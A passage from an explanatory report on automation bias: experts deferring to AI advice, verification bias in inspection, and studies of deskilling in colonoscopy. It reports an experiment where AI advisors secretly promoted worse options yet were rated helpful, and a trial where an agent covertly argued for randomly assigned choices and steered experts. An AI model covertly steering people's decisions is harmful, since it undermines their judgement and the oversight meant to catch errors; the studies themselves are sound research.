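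Inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and for 19.8% when it was wrong. For moderately experienced readers the figures were 81.3% and 24.8%, and for very experienced readers 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but very experienced readers still misclassified more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

These percentages cover only the cases with wrong suggestions, so they aren't comparable with the pathologists' 7%. The comparison is also with correct suggestions instead of no suggestion, so part of the gap comes from the help readers got from good advice. The 30% error rate, which is higher than a clinic would probably tolerate, could have made readers more suspicious than usual, and the absence of real patients could have made them less careful.

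In a smaller experiment, wrong advice swayed less experienced readers but not the very experienced group. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (title shortened) tested nine readers on 20 scans of brain arteries, with and without AI findings. Of the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. The figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

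The difference between the two tasks might explain the results. The false aneurysm findings pointed to a particular place on the scan, often a harmless variation in an artery that an experienced reader could recognise. A suggested BI-RADS category is an overall grade, and choosing between neighbouring grades is partly a matter of judgement. If this is right, expertise protects best when the specialist can test a specific claim against the raw evidence.

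Other results are mixed. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Among the pathologists, those with more than 15 years' experience relied on the model less than those with under five, by about 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1. But specialists who generally rely less on a model also make less use of its good advice.

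Requarth cites a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. Six readers is a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that the best specialists are the least at risk. Requarth also describes an experiment in which estate agents valued properties after seeing manipulated listing prices and anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

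Experts may be most open to influence when a question has no single right answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, analyse data with an AI agent. For each of four analytical choices, the agent was randomly assigned to favour one of two defensible options. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would mean no influence. The agent's random preference therefore decided most of the experts' choices, though this was not automation bias as such, because neither option was wrong.

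### What explanations add

A natural remedy is to have the model give its reasons. Researchers at Harvard Business School, the University of Washington and MIT Solve, MIT's social-enterprise programme, tested this with 228 evaluators. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes them all as experienced, but the original paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), lists 72 experts and 156 students or recent graduates. Even the experts were classed as such for being MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates, rather than for a record of good decisions.

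The evaluators decided which of 48 real entries to a health competition should go forward. Each worked under two of three conditions: without AI help, with pass-or-fail recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, or with the same recommendations plus written rationales. A timer counted down two and a half minutes per entry. Three of the five criteria were factual, such as whether the entrant had built a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

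| GPT-4's recommendation | Agreement when working alone | With recommendation only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The recommendation alone accounted for most of the increase in agreement. Explanations made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion. An evaluator can check the application to verify a claim that there is no prototype, but a fluent paragraph about weak quality offers much less to check. The paragraph also comes from the same model as the verdict, so it isn't independent support for it. The researchers found no general difference between experts and non-experts in how much the AI influenced their decisions.

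The increased agreement apparently did not lead to better choices. In the original paper, evaluators given recommendations without explanations selected entries that outside judges rated higher than the selections of evaluators working alone or with explained recommendations. A later conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that evaluators did better with either form of AI recommendation than alone, and that explanations added no benefit. The newest version, which Wright quotes, again reports an improvement only from recommendations without explanations. It adds that explanations led evaluators to reject more entries that an expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but none reports that explanations improved the decisions.

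The newest version concludes that explanations "suppress productive overrides by substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The original paper's data on mouse clicks only partly fit this conclusion. With explanations, evaluators who clicked around an entry more were more likely to overrule a rejection on factual grounds, so some of them used the rationale as a prompt to look further. The click data can't show whether their doubts arose before or after they looked.

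Other experiments suggest that explanations affect reliance more dependably than they affect accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a 2026 experiment, written explanations somewhat increased reliance on an AI's predictions without substantially changing accuracy. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes a study by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors when it explained itself and from 37.5% when it showed only its estimated chance of being right. In the revised paper, however, the differences among the four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055), and the researchers now conclude that no single kind works best for every task.

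### Rejecting correct advice

Specialists also make the opposite mistake of failing to use automation that is more reliable than they think, which Parasuraman and Victor Riley called "disuse" in 1997. Later researchers have studied a related tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperforms them. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, took account of participants' past experience with computer aids because a senior radiologist warned that many colleagues had bad memories of earlier systems.

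The same group can both accept wrong advice and reject good advice. Rosbach and colleagues thought the pathologists in their study seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their own first estimates, whether or not the model was right. Participants in the formaldehyde simulator who departed from the correct settings were also rejecting good advice.

When the model is more accurate than the specialist, the specialist has more opportunities to cause harm by wrongly rejecting its advice than by wrongly accepting it. The reverse is true when the specialist is more accurate. Suppose that in 1,000 cases the model would be right in 950 and the specialist, working alone, in 850. If both are right in 820 cases, only the model is right in 130 and only the specialist in 30. The specialist then has 130 chances to reject advice that would have corrected a mistake, and 30 chances to accept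 advice that introduces one. The difference of 100 equals 950 − 850, and it would be the same however much their errors overlapped.

This can reverse when one error does more harm than the other. If accepting a wrong figure could implode a tank and rejecting a right one only wastes some nitrogen, the 30 cases matter more than the 130. In this example, the 30 outweigh the 130 once a wrongful acceptance does a little over four times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

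Whether the AI or a person is more accurate also depends on the kind of case. In the skin-diagnosis study, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, and people did better when an image had atypical features or unrelated marks. A clinician who trusted the AI equally on both would defer too much on the unusual images and too little on the subtle ones. Telling that clinician to trust the AI less would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

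## Why confirming the model can look like competence

A specialist who approves everything a good model recommends will usually be right. They also work quickly and never disagree with colleagues who approve everything too, so a manager could easily take them for one of the best on the team. While the model works well, their results look much like those of a specialist who catches most of its mistakes.

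### A thousand welds

Suppose inspectors at a pipe factory use X-ray images to decide whether welds are sound or defective. A model's verdict appears beside each image, and the inspector makes the final decision. Over 1,000 welds, the model is right on 950, while an inspector working alone would be right on 900.

Two inspectors, a reviewer and a confirmer, check a model's verdicts on 1,000 welds, and the model is right about 950 of them. The reviewer compares every verdict with the image, catches 60% of the model's 50 errors (30 welds) and wrongly overrules 2% of its 950 correct verdicts (19 welds). The reviewer therefore overrules the model on 49 welds, agrees with it on 951, and makes 950 + 30 − 19 = 961 correct decisions. The confirmer approves every verdict and gets 950 right.

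Then the factory switches to a steel that looks different on X-rays, and the model is right on only 800 of the next 1,000 welds. At the same rates as before, the reviewer catches 120 of the 200 errors and wrongly overturns 16 of the 800 correct results.

| | Reviewer | Confirmer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right on 950** | | |
| Final accuracy | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Agreement rate | 95.1% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 0% |
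| **Model right on 800** | | |
| Final accuracy | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| Agreement rate | 86.4% | 100% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 0% |

With the better model, the reviewer's work adds only 11 correct decisions per 1,000, which a manager would struggle to notice. More than a quarter of the time, two confirmers working on separate batches of 1,000 would differ by at least 11 correct decisions because one batch contained more of the model's errors by chance. With the worse model, the reviewer's work adds 104 correct decisions per 1,000, and the confirmer makes twice as many mistakes as an inspector with no model.

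The example favors the reviewer in two ways. First, it assumes that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same when the steel changes, although the images that confuse the model may also confuse a person. Second, a weld is either sound or defective, so overruling a wrong verdict always produces the right one, whereas an operator who rejects a wrong valve setting can still enter another wrong setting.

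### Agreement rate and catch rate

The agreement rate depends on how often an inspector overrules the model, not on whether the inspector was right to do so. If all 49 of the reviewer's changes had overturned correct verdicts, only 901 decisions would be right, compared with 999 if all 49 had overturned wrong ones. The agreement rate would still be 95.1% in both cases.

Accuracy depends on whether the changes were right, but most of it comes from the model. The confirmer gets 950 decisions right just by accepting the model's output. The catch rate covers only the 50 cases that the model got wrong, of which the reviewer catches 30 and the confirmer catches none.

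A catch rate should be reported with the share of correct verdicts that the inspector wrongly overrules, because an inspector who reversed every verdict would catch every error. Calculating either figure requires finding out which welds were really defective, for example by cutting them open. A good model makes few errors, so the measured catch rate will be imprecise. An inspector who catches 30 of 50 errors could have a long-run catch rate anywhere from about 46% to 72%. If the factory verified only a fifth of the welds and the inspector caught 6 of 10 errors, the range would be about 31% to 83%.

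Consistency between inspectors can mislead a manager in the same way. Two confirmers agree on every weld, while two reviewers working independently, at the rates in the example, would disagree on about 61 welds in 1,000. A factory that treats disagreement as a sign of poor training would retrain the reviewers.

### Investigating only the disagreements

When an inspector overrules the model, somebody has a reason to check the weld again, perhaps by cutting it open or asking a senior inspector. When the inspector confirms the model's verdict, nobody has that reason, and the pipe ships. The factory's staff therefore learn a lot about cases where inspector and model disagree and very little about cases where they agree, which is a form of selective feedback. Statisticians call a similar problem in medical testing verification bias. It occurs when patients who test positive are more likely to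 get the follow-up examination that would show whether the result was right.

Suppose the factory investigates only overruled verdicts. After the first 1,000 welds, the reviewer has 19 mistakes on record and the confirmer has none. The reviewer has actually made 39 mistakes, because 20 of the model's errors also got through, while the confirmer has made 50. The records therefore wrongly rank the confirmer above the reviewer. They also make the reviewer's judgement look poor, since 19 of the 49 investigations, or 39%, found that the model had been right.

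An inspector who understands this has a reason to confirm even when in doubt. Snellman's weather forecasters had the same incentive. The incentive is stronger if the software requires a written reason for changing a verdict but not for approving one.

The factory will also underestimate the model's error rate if it counts only the errors that come to light. Based on the reviewer's welds, it will estimate 3% when the true rate is 5%, and 12% when the true rate rises to 20% after the change of steel. That jump would still alert anyone watching the estimates. Based on the confirmer's welds, it will estimate zero both before and after the change.

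Later failures reveal some wrong approvals. A defective weld may leak under test pressure, for example, and the factory can then trace it to the inspector who passed it. Selective feedback does the most harm when wrong approvals cause no visible failure, or cause one only years later.

Confirming the model's output causes a further problem if engineers train the next version on the inspectors' final decisions. The confirmer's 1,000 decisions contain 50 wrong labels, all of them the old model's errors, so training on them teaches the new model to repeat those errors. The reviewer's decisions contain 39 wrong labels, 20 from the model and 19 from the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer's mistakes follow no pattern, they should do less damage, because correct labels on similar images will outweigh them.

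If engineers test the model against the same decisions, its measured accuracy is only its agreement rate with the inspector. The model scores 95.1% against the reviewer's decisions and 100% against the confirmer's. After the change of steel, its true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 86.4% against the reviewer's and still 100% against the confirmer's.

### Measures of success that reward confirmation

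A company that has paid for an advisory system will want to know whether its specialists use it, and the share of recommendations they accept is easy to count. That share is a reasonable measure of use, since a system that everyone ignores is a waste of money, but it is misleading as a measure of performance. In the example, the inspector's agreement rate falls from 95.1% to 86.4% just when the inspector becomes most valuable. A project team watching that rate might conclude that the inspector had turned against the system.

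Acceptance of a model's recommendations can measure performance only if those recommendations are known to be correct. They were in the formaldehyde simulator, but nobody running a real plant has that assurance. A project team that copies the measure from a simulator to a real plant is assuming that the model is accurate.

The amount of work a person finishes can also be a misleading sign of competence. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals with varying expertise in data science thought aloud while using the same AI agent on a test that a major US company uses to hire data scientists. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often left some of the test unfinished to break the problem into parts and examine the agent's output. An employer who scored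 only completion would therefore have marked down some of the people who were checking most carefully. Because the study had only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, it can't show that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

User satisfaction is weak evidence too. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people with no stated expertise in the subject consulted AI advisors about financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Two of the three advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and they raised the odds that a participant would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called those two advisors helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Specialists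 might be harder to fool in their own field, but a survey of whether they find the system useful would not establish that.

### The October 2026 Anthropic trial

Agreement is hard to interpret in ordinary work because a good model and a good specialist will often reach the same answer independently. Researchers can get around this by randomizing the model's recommendations. If a coin flip decides each one, a specialist who ignores them will agree half the time, and any agreement above that rate is due to the model's influence.

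Herdagdelen and colleagues used this design in their trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference. They were testing the common assumption, set out in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. All participants had passed a test of causal inference, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

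Each participant analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the farms had enrolled. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or end it, and would extend it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. Participants worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and had to make four analytical decisions along the way:

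- whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare how enrolled and other farms had changed over time, or to compare the farms directly and adjust for their differences;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

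Both options were defensible each time, and the choice between them could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it, as KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains. None of the participants suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance.

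People agreed with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions overall. Agreement was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the choice of farms. If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, then 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other. The difference of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83) is the effect of the coin flip.

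Most participants had not formed a view when the agent gave its answer. The agent answered first in 77% of the decisions, so anchoring probably explains part of the result. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 cases, a participant had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 percentage points. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two choices in the plan, the analyst accepted its recommendation in a single line.

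The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. 54% of participants recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, and 36% did when it favoured ending it. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). The agent's lean may also have led some people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (23 points, p = 0.110). The researchers suggest that once participants had an estimate, they had little left to decide because of the board's threshold.

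But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the coin flips for those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this holds up, someone who watched only the final decision would have missed most of the agent's influence on it.

After the task, participants explained in writing why they had made each choice, without access to their conversation with the agent. In these explanations, about 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, at times almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. When asked about the final recommendation, 52% considered it more their own than the agent's. Participants who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident as those who had departed from it at least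 once, with averages of 71 and 73 on a scale from 0 to 100.

The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and these answers don't show that they were dishonest. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people persuaded by a colleague usually give the colleague's argument without naming the colleague. Some participants would probably have given the same reasons without the model, because there are only so many good reasons to prefer yield per hectare. Still, a manager who asks a specialist to justify a decision can get a fluent, sensible answer that came from the model.

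### Amplified preferences and decisions without a right answer

The agent in the trial argued for one side because the researchers had told it to. An agent that presented both options evenly might have had much less influence, so 86% is not an estimate of how often experts defer in everyday work. But agents also favor some options without being told to. In a separate check, an agent that was not assigned a side chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

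The trial used one task with synthetic data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Someone new to weighting farms has less reason to resist advice than a plant operator looking at a familiar tank. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect. With 50 participants, however, only a large difference would have shown up. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 people had begun, which gives slightly less protection than registering it beforehand.

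The greatest limit of the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues as evidence on automation bias is that none of the decisions had a correct answer, so nobody can calculate how often the experts caught errors. They chose such decisions on purpose, pointing out that most research on over-reliance assumes a right answer. Their trial shows how far an agent can determine experts' choices and how little of this appears in the experts' own accounts, but not how many of those experts would have accepted a false statement.

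There was also evidence that the agent helped. 新智元 reports that 11 further participants chose to work without AI and that the researchers graded all the analyses without knowing who had used it. Six of the 11 had made a serious error in method or code, compared with 3 of the 50 who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The group without AI was small, and because its members chose to work that way, they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the difference in errors is large, and it gives analysts a sensible reason to trust the agent's code. It doesn't give them a reason to trust the agent's choice of one defensible measure over another, but an analyst who has just watched the agent write faultless code may trust that choice too.

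### Is it rational to defer?

Inspectors can have a good reason to confirm the model's output. The model is right on 95% of the welds and the inspector alone on 90%, so an inspector who has to choose between the two should follow the model.

The defence holds even when the inspector has looked at the image and disagrees with the model. Suppose that, working alone, this inspector would judge correctly only the 30 model errors that the reviewer catches. To be right on 900 welds in total, the inspector must then be wrong on 80 of the 950 that the model gets right. The two therefore disagree on 110 welds, and the model is right on 80 of them, or 73%, so an inspector who knows only that they disagree should back the model.

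Careful review can even do harm. If *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct verdicts that the inspector wrongly overrules, then

final accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *aw*

Review improves on the model only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce. This happens when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *aw*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrules. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs, review lowers accuracy once the model is right more than 96.8% of the time. With a model that is right on 99% of welds, the reviewer would correct 6 errors in 1,000 welds and introduce about 20, so accuracy would drop to 97.6%, compared with 99% for a reviewer who confirmed every output.

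So deferring can be the best policy available, and a specialist who defers to a model with a good record deserves no blame for it. But that doesn't make the specialist a safeguard, because the confirmer makes exactly the same mistakes as the model. If the factory removed the confirmer and decided which pipes to ship using the model's output alone, it would make the same 50 wrong decisions.

This matters when someone works out how safe the process is. An engineer who multiplies the two error rates, 5% and 10%, will expect wrong decisions on only 0.5% of the welds. If the specialist only confirms the model's output, the figure is 5%.

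The defence also depends on the model being more accurate than the inspector, which somebody has to keep checking. When the steel changes, the model is right on 800 welds and the inspector alone would be right on 900, so deferring becomes the worse policy. Inspectors who simply confirm the model's output can't discover this from the welds they approve. The factory could discover it by cutting open a random sample of welds every week. It would then be reasonable to let inspectors follow the model between samples, with the weekly sample as the safeguard.

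An inspector can follow the model in some disagreements and their own judgement in others. The reviewer in the example does better this way than by always following either one, keeping their own judgement on the 30 welds where the model is wrong and accepting the model's on 61 of the 80 where it is right. To do this, the reviewer needs some evidence about the particular weld, such as a dark line they recognise as a scratch on the film. Whether real specialists can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart has to be measured.

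Anyone who fully accepts the argument for deference should also accept that, if an inspector can't improve on the model, the approval step wastes skilled time. The factory could have the inspector do the cutting and testing instead. It might still want a person to take legal responsibility or to handle images the model can't read. Those are good reasons to employ an inspector, but they don't reduce the number of wrong verdicts that get through.

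### Several approvals and several evaluations

Organisations often collect several signatures on an important decision, assuming that each adds some assurance. The amount depends on how much more likely the signer is to approve a correct output than a wrong one. The reviewer approves 98% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones, a ratio of 2.45 to 1. Before review, the odds that a verdict is right are 19 to 1. One approval raises them to about 47 to 1. Three such approvals, from reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated, raise them to about 279 to 1, so 99.6% of the verdicts that pass all three are right.

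If 95% of a model's verdicts are right, a specialist who approves all of them adds no evidence that any one is right. After three such specialists have signed, 95% of the verdicts are still right, but the paperwork looks the same as if each specialist had checked them independently.

The trial suggests how this could happen across a whole field. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that if many teams use the same model with the same default preferences, their agreement may be a false consensus. They were partly concerned about AI safety studies, where people may analyze a model using that same model or one much like it. Ordinary review might miss this. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, notes that an analysis can look sound, with correct code and calculations, but depend heavily on choices its author barely considered.

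In the trial, coin flips determined which way the agent pushed each participant on each decision. It pushed about half of them each way, so their choices would have varied even though most of them followed the agent. An agent with a fixed preference would push them all the same way. If people follow the agent equally readily in both directions, about 46 of the 50 would have measured productivity by yield per hectare with an agent that preferred that measure. A board that saw those 46 analyses might conclude that the profession had settled the question. If the agent had preferred yield per unit of cost, about 46 of the same 50 people would have used that measure instead.

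## How dependence develops in a person and in an industrial organisation

Dependence on an advisory system takes time to develop, whereas a specialist can accept a wrong recommendation on the first day. As dependence develops, the specialist stops doing part of the work unaided, and the employer comes to assume that the model will always be available.

### Which skills fade first

In experiments on skill retention, people usually learn a task, go weeks or months without practice, and are then tested again. According to Gan and Gan, the meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues found that skills fade faster in tasks that are cognitive or depend on accuracy than in physical ones. They also cite a 2020 review by Vlasblom and colleagues of safety-critical professions, which found that retention depended on the initial training, later practice or refresher courses, and the complexity of the task.

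This difference in how skills fade is unfortunate for people who use advisory systems, because they stop practising the skill that fades soonest. The operator in the formaldehyde plant no longer practises diagnosis, only the valve movements, which would have lasted longest anyway. The airline pilots described earlier showed the same pattern.

Retention experiments are a poor guide to how fast this happens, because the operator is not idle. Someone who reads correct diagnoses all year may keep some ability to make one, and may still handle a few upsets unaided. Gan and Gan use a simple piece of accounting that allows for partial practice:

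next period's ability = *q* × current ability + what practice and training add

Here *q* is the share of ability that survives a period without practice. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the operator's practice adds 0.1 each period, which holds ability steady at 1. If the advisory system halves the amount of practice, ability falls to 0.95 after one period and about 0.8 after five, and it settles at 0.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a specialist who still does some unaided work could lose a good deal of skill without a sudden drop that a colleague would notice.

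### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

The best-known field measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared how often experienced endoscopists found adenomas when working without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it.

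The four clinics, all in Poland, began using the AI between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The date then determined whether the AI was on, so the endoscopists worked with it on some days and without it on others. For their main comparison, the researchers excluded the AI days and the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived. That left 795 unaided colonoscopies from the roughly three months before the AI arrived and 648 from the roughly three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

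The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The rate fell at all four clinics. After the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later colonoscopies.

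The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a fall in the rate could mean that endoscopists missed more adenomas or that fewer patients had them.

### Lost skill, less effort or different patients

Assigning AI use by date made AI days comparable with non-AI days in the same months, but it didn't make patients seen before the AI was introduced comparable with those seen afterwards. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate,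 and more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusts for age and sex, but it can't adjust for differences that the clinics didn't record. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of the patients.

The results on AI days make a change in patients more plausible. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. With similar patients and undiminished skill, the clinics should therefore have done better on AI days than before the AI arrived. Instead they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier unaided rate, although the difference could be due to chance. Rates could have been lower on both kinds of day because the later patients had fewer adenomas, or because the endoscopists had become less vigilant on all days.

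Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. Such trials usually compare AI-assisted colonoscopies with unaided ones from the same period, which in this study would show AI raising the detection rate from 22.4% to 25.3%. If exposure to AI had lowered the unaided rate, part of that apparent benefit would be a decline in the comparison group. The same problem could affect trials of advisory systems in other fields when the same specialists work both with and without the system.

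Regression to the mean could also explain part of the drop. A clinic with an unusually high rate in one three-month period will tend to have a lower one in the next, even if its staff's skill hasn't changed. The two clinics that started highest, at 39.7% and 29.4%, fell the most, by 12.1 and 8.4 points. The decline was also concentrated in a few people. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

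Loss of skill through lack of practice is one of the less likely explanations for the fall in detection rate. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still performed 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without it, plus any among the 400 that the researchers set aside, so their unaided practice on such patients fell by less than a fifth. They may have lost more practice when screening was suspended, but doctors with decades of experience are very unlikely to lose a fifth of their detection rate in three months for that reason.

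Habits could change much faster. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to decision support become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on. An endoscopist who has learned to wait for a marker might search less thoroughly when the AI is off, though the experiment didn't test whether the habit carries over.

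In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or misleading. If the endoscopists had redirected their effort usefully, some other result should have improved. But the number of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most for cancer, barely changed, from 0.062 per colonoscopy before exposure to AI to 0.063 after. That gives no sign of a benefit, but it also suggests that the endoscopists were mostly finding fewer of the less dangerous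 growths.

In a reply printed with van de Sande and colleagues' letter, three of the Polish study's researchers said their work was designed to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect was real. News coverage has been less cautious. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news report republished by *Scientific American*, appeared under a summary stating that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". It also cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, though their worry doesn't show that they had lost any.

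### Later results from Japan and Norway

Other colonoscopy studies have not found the same decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the installation got better at unaided detection, while the others stayed about the same.

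Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for reasons unrelated to AI, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Everyone in the Polish study was highly experienced, so the editorial is mistaken when it says the decline there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists.

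*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without the AI, and cancers more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. If so, doctors perform worse while using it, which is a separate problem from lost skill. But invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than tiny growths, so a twofold difference may mean that more patients with cancer were in the rooms without AI, despite the matching.

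The most direct test so far comes from Norway. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

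| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better with the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Six endoscopists did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two did the same, which is roughly what chance would produce.

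For the experienced group, the estimate is uncertain enough to allow a fall of up to about five points, from 28.3% to about 23%. The study is therefore hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the six points in Poland, but a smaller loss could have gone undetected. It also did not count polyps under 5 mm, which may account for much of the Polish decline. The experienced endoscopists had gained nothing from the AI while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything.

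Pedersen and colleagues point to another difference between the two studies. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. A habit of waiting for markers might persist as long as the markers keep coming back and disappear once they stop. That would fit both results and mean that the Polish doctors had kept their ability. Nobody has tested this by measuring the same endoscopists in both situations. As of December 2026, the evidence doesn't establish that AI erodes endoscopists' skill, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the studies inconsistent.

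### An accounting firm without its software

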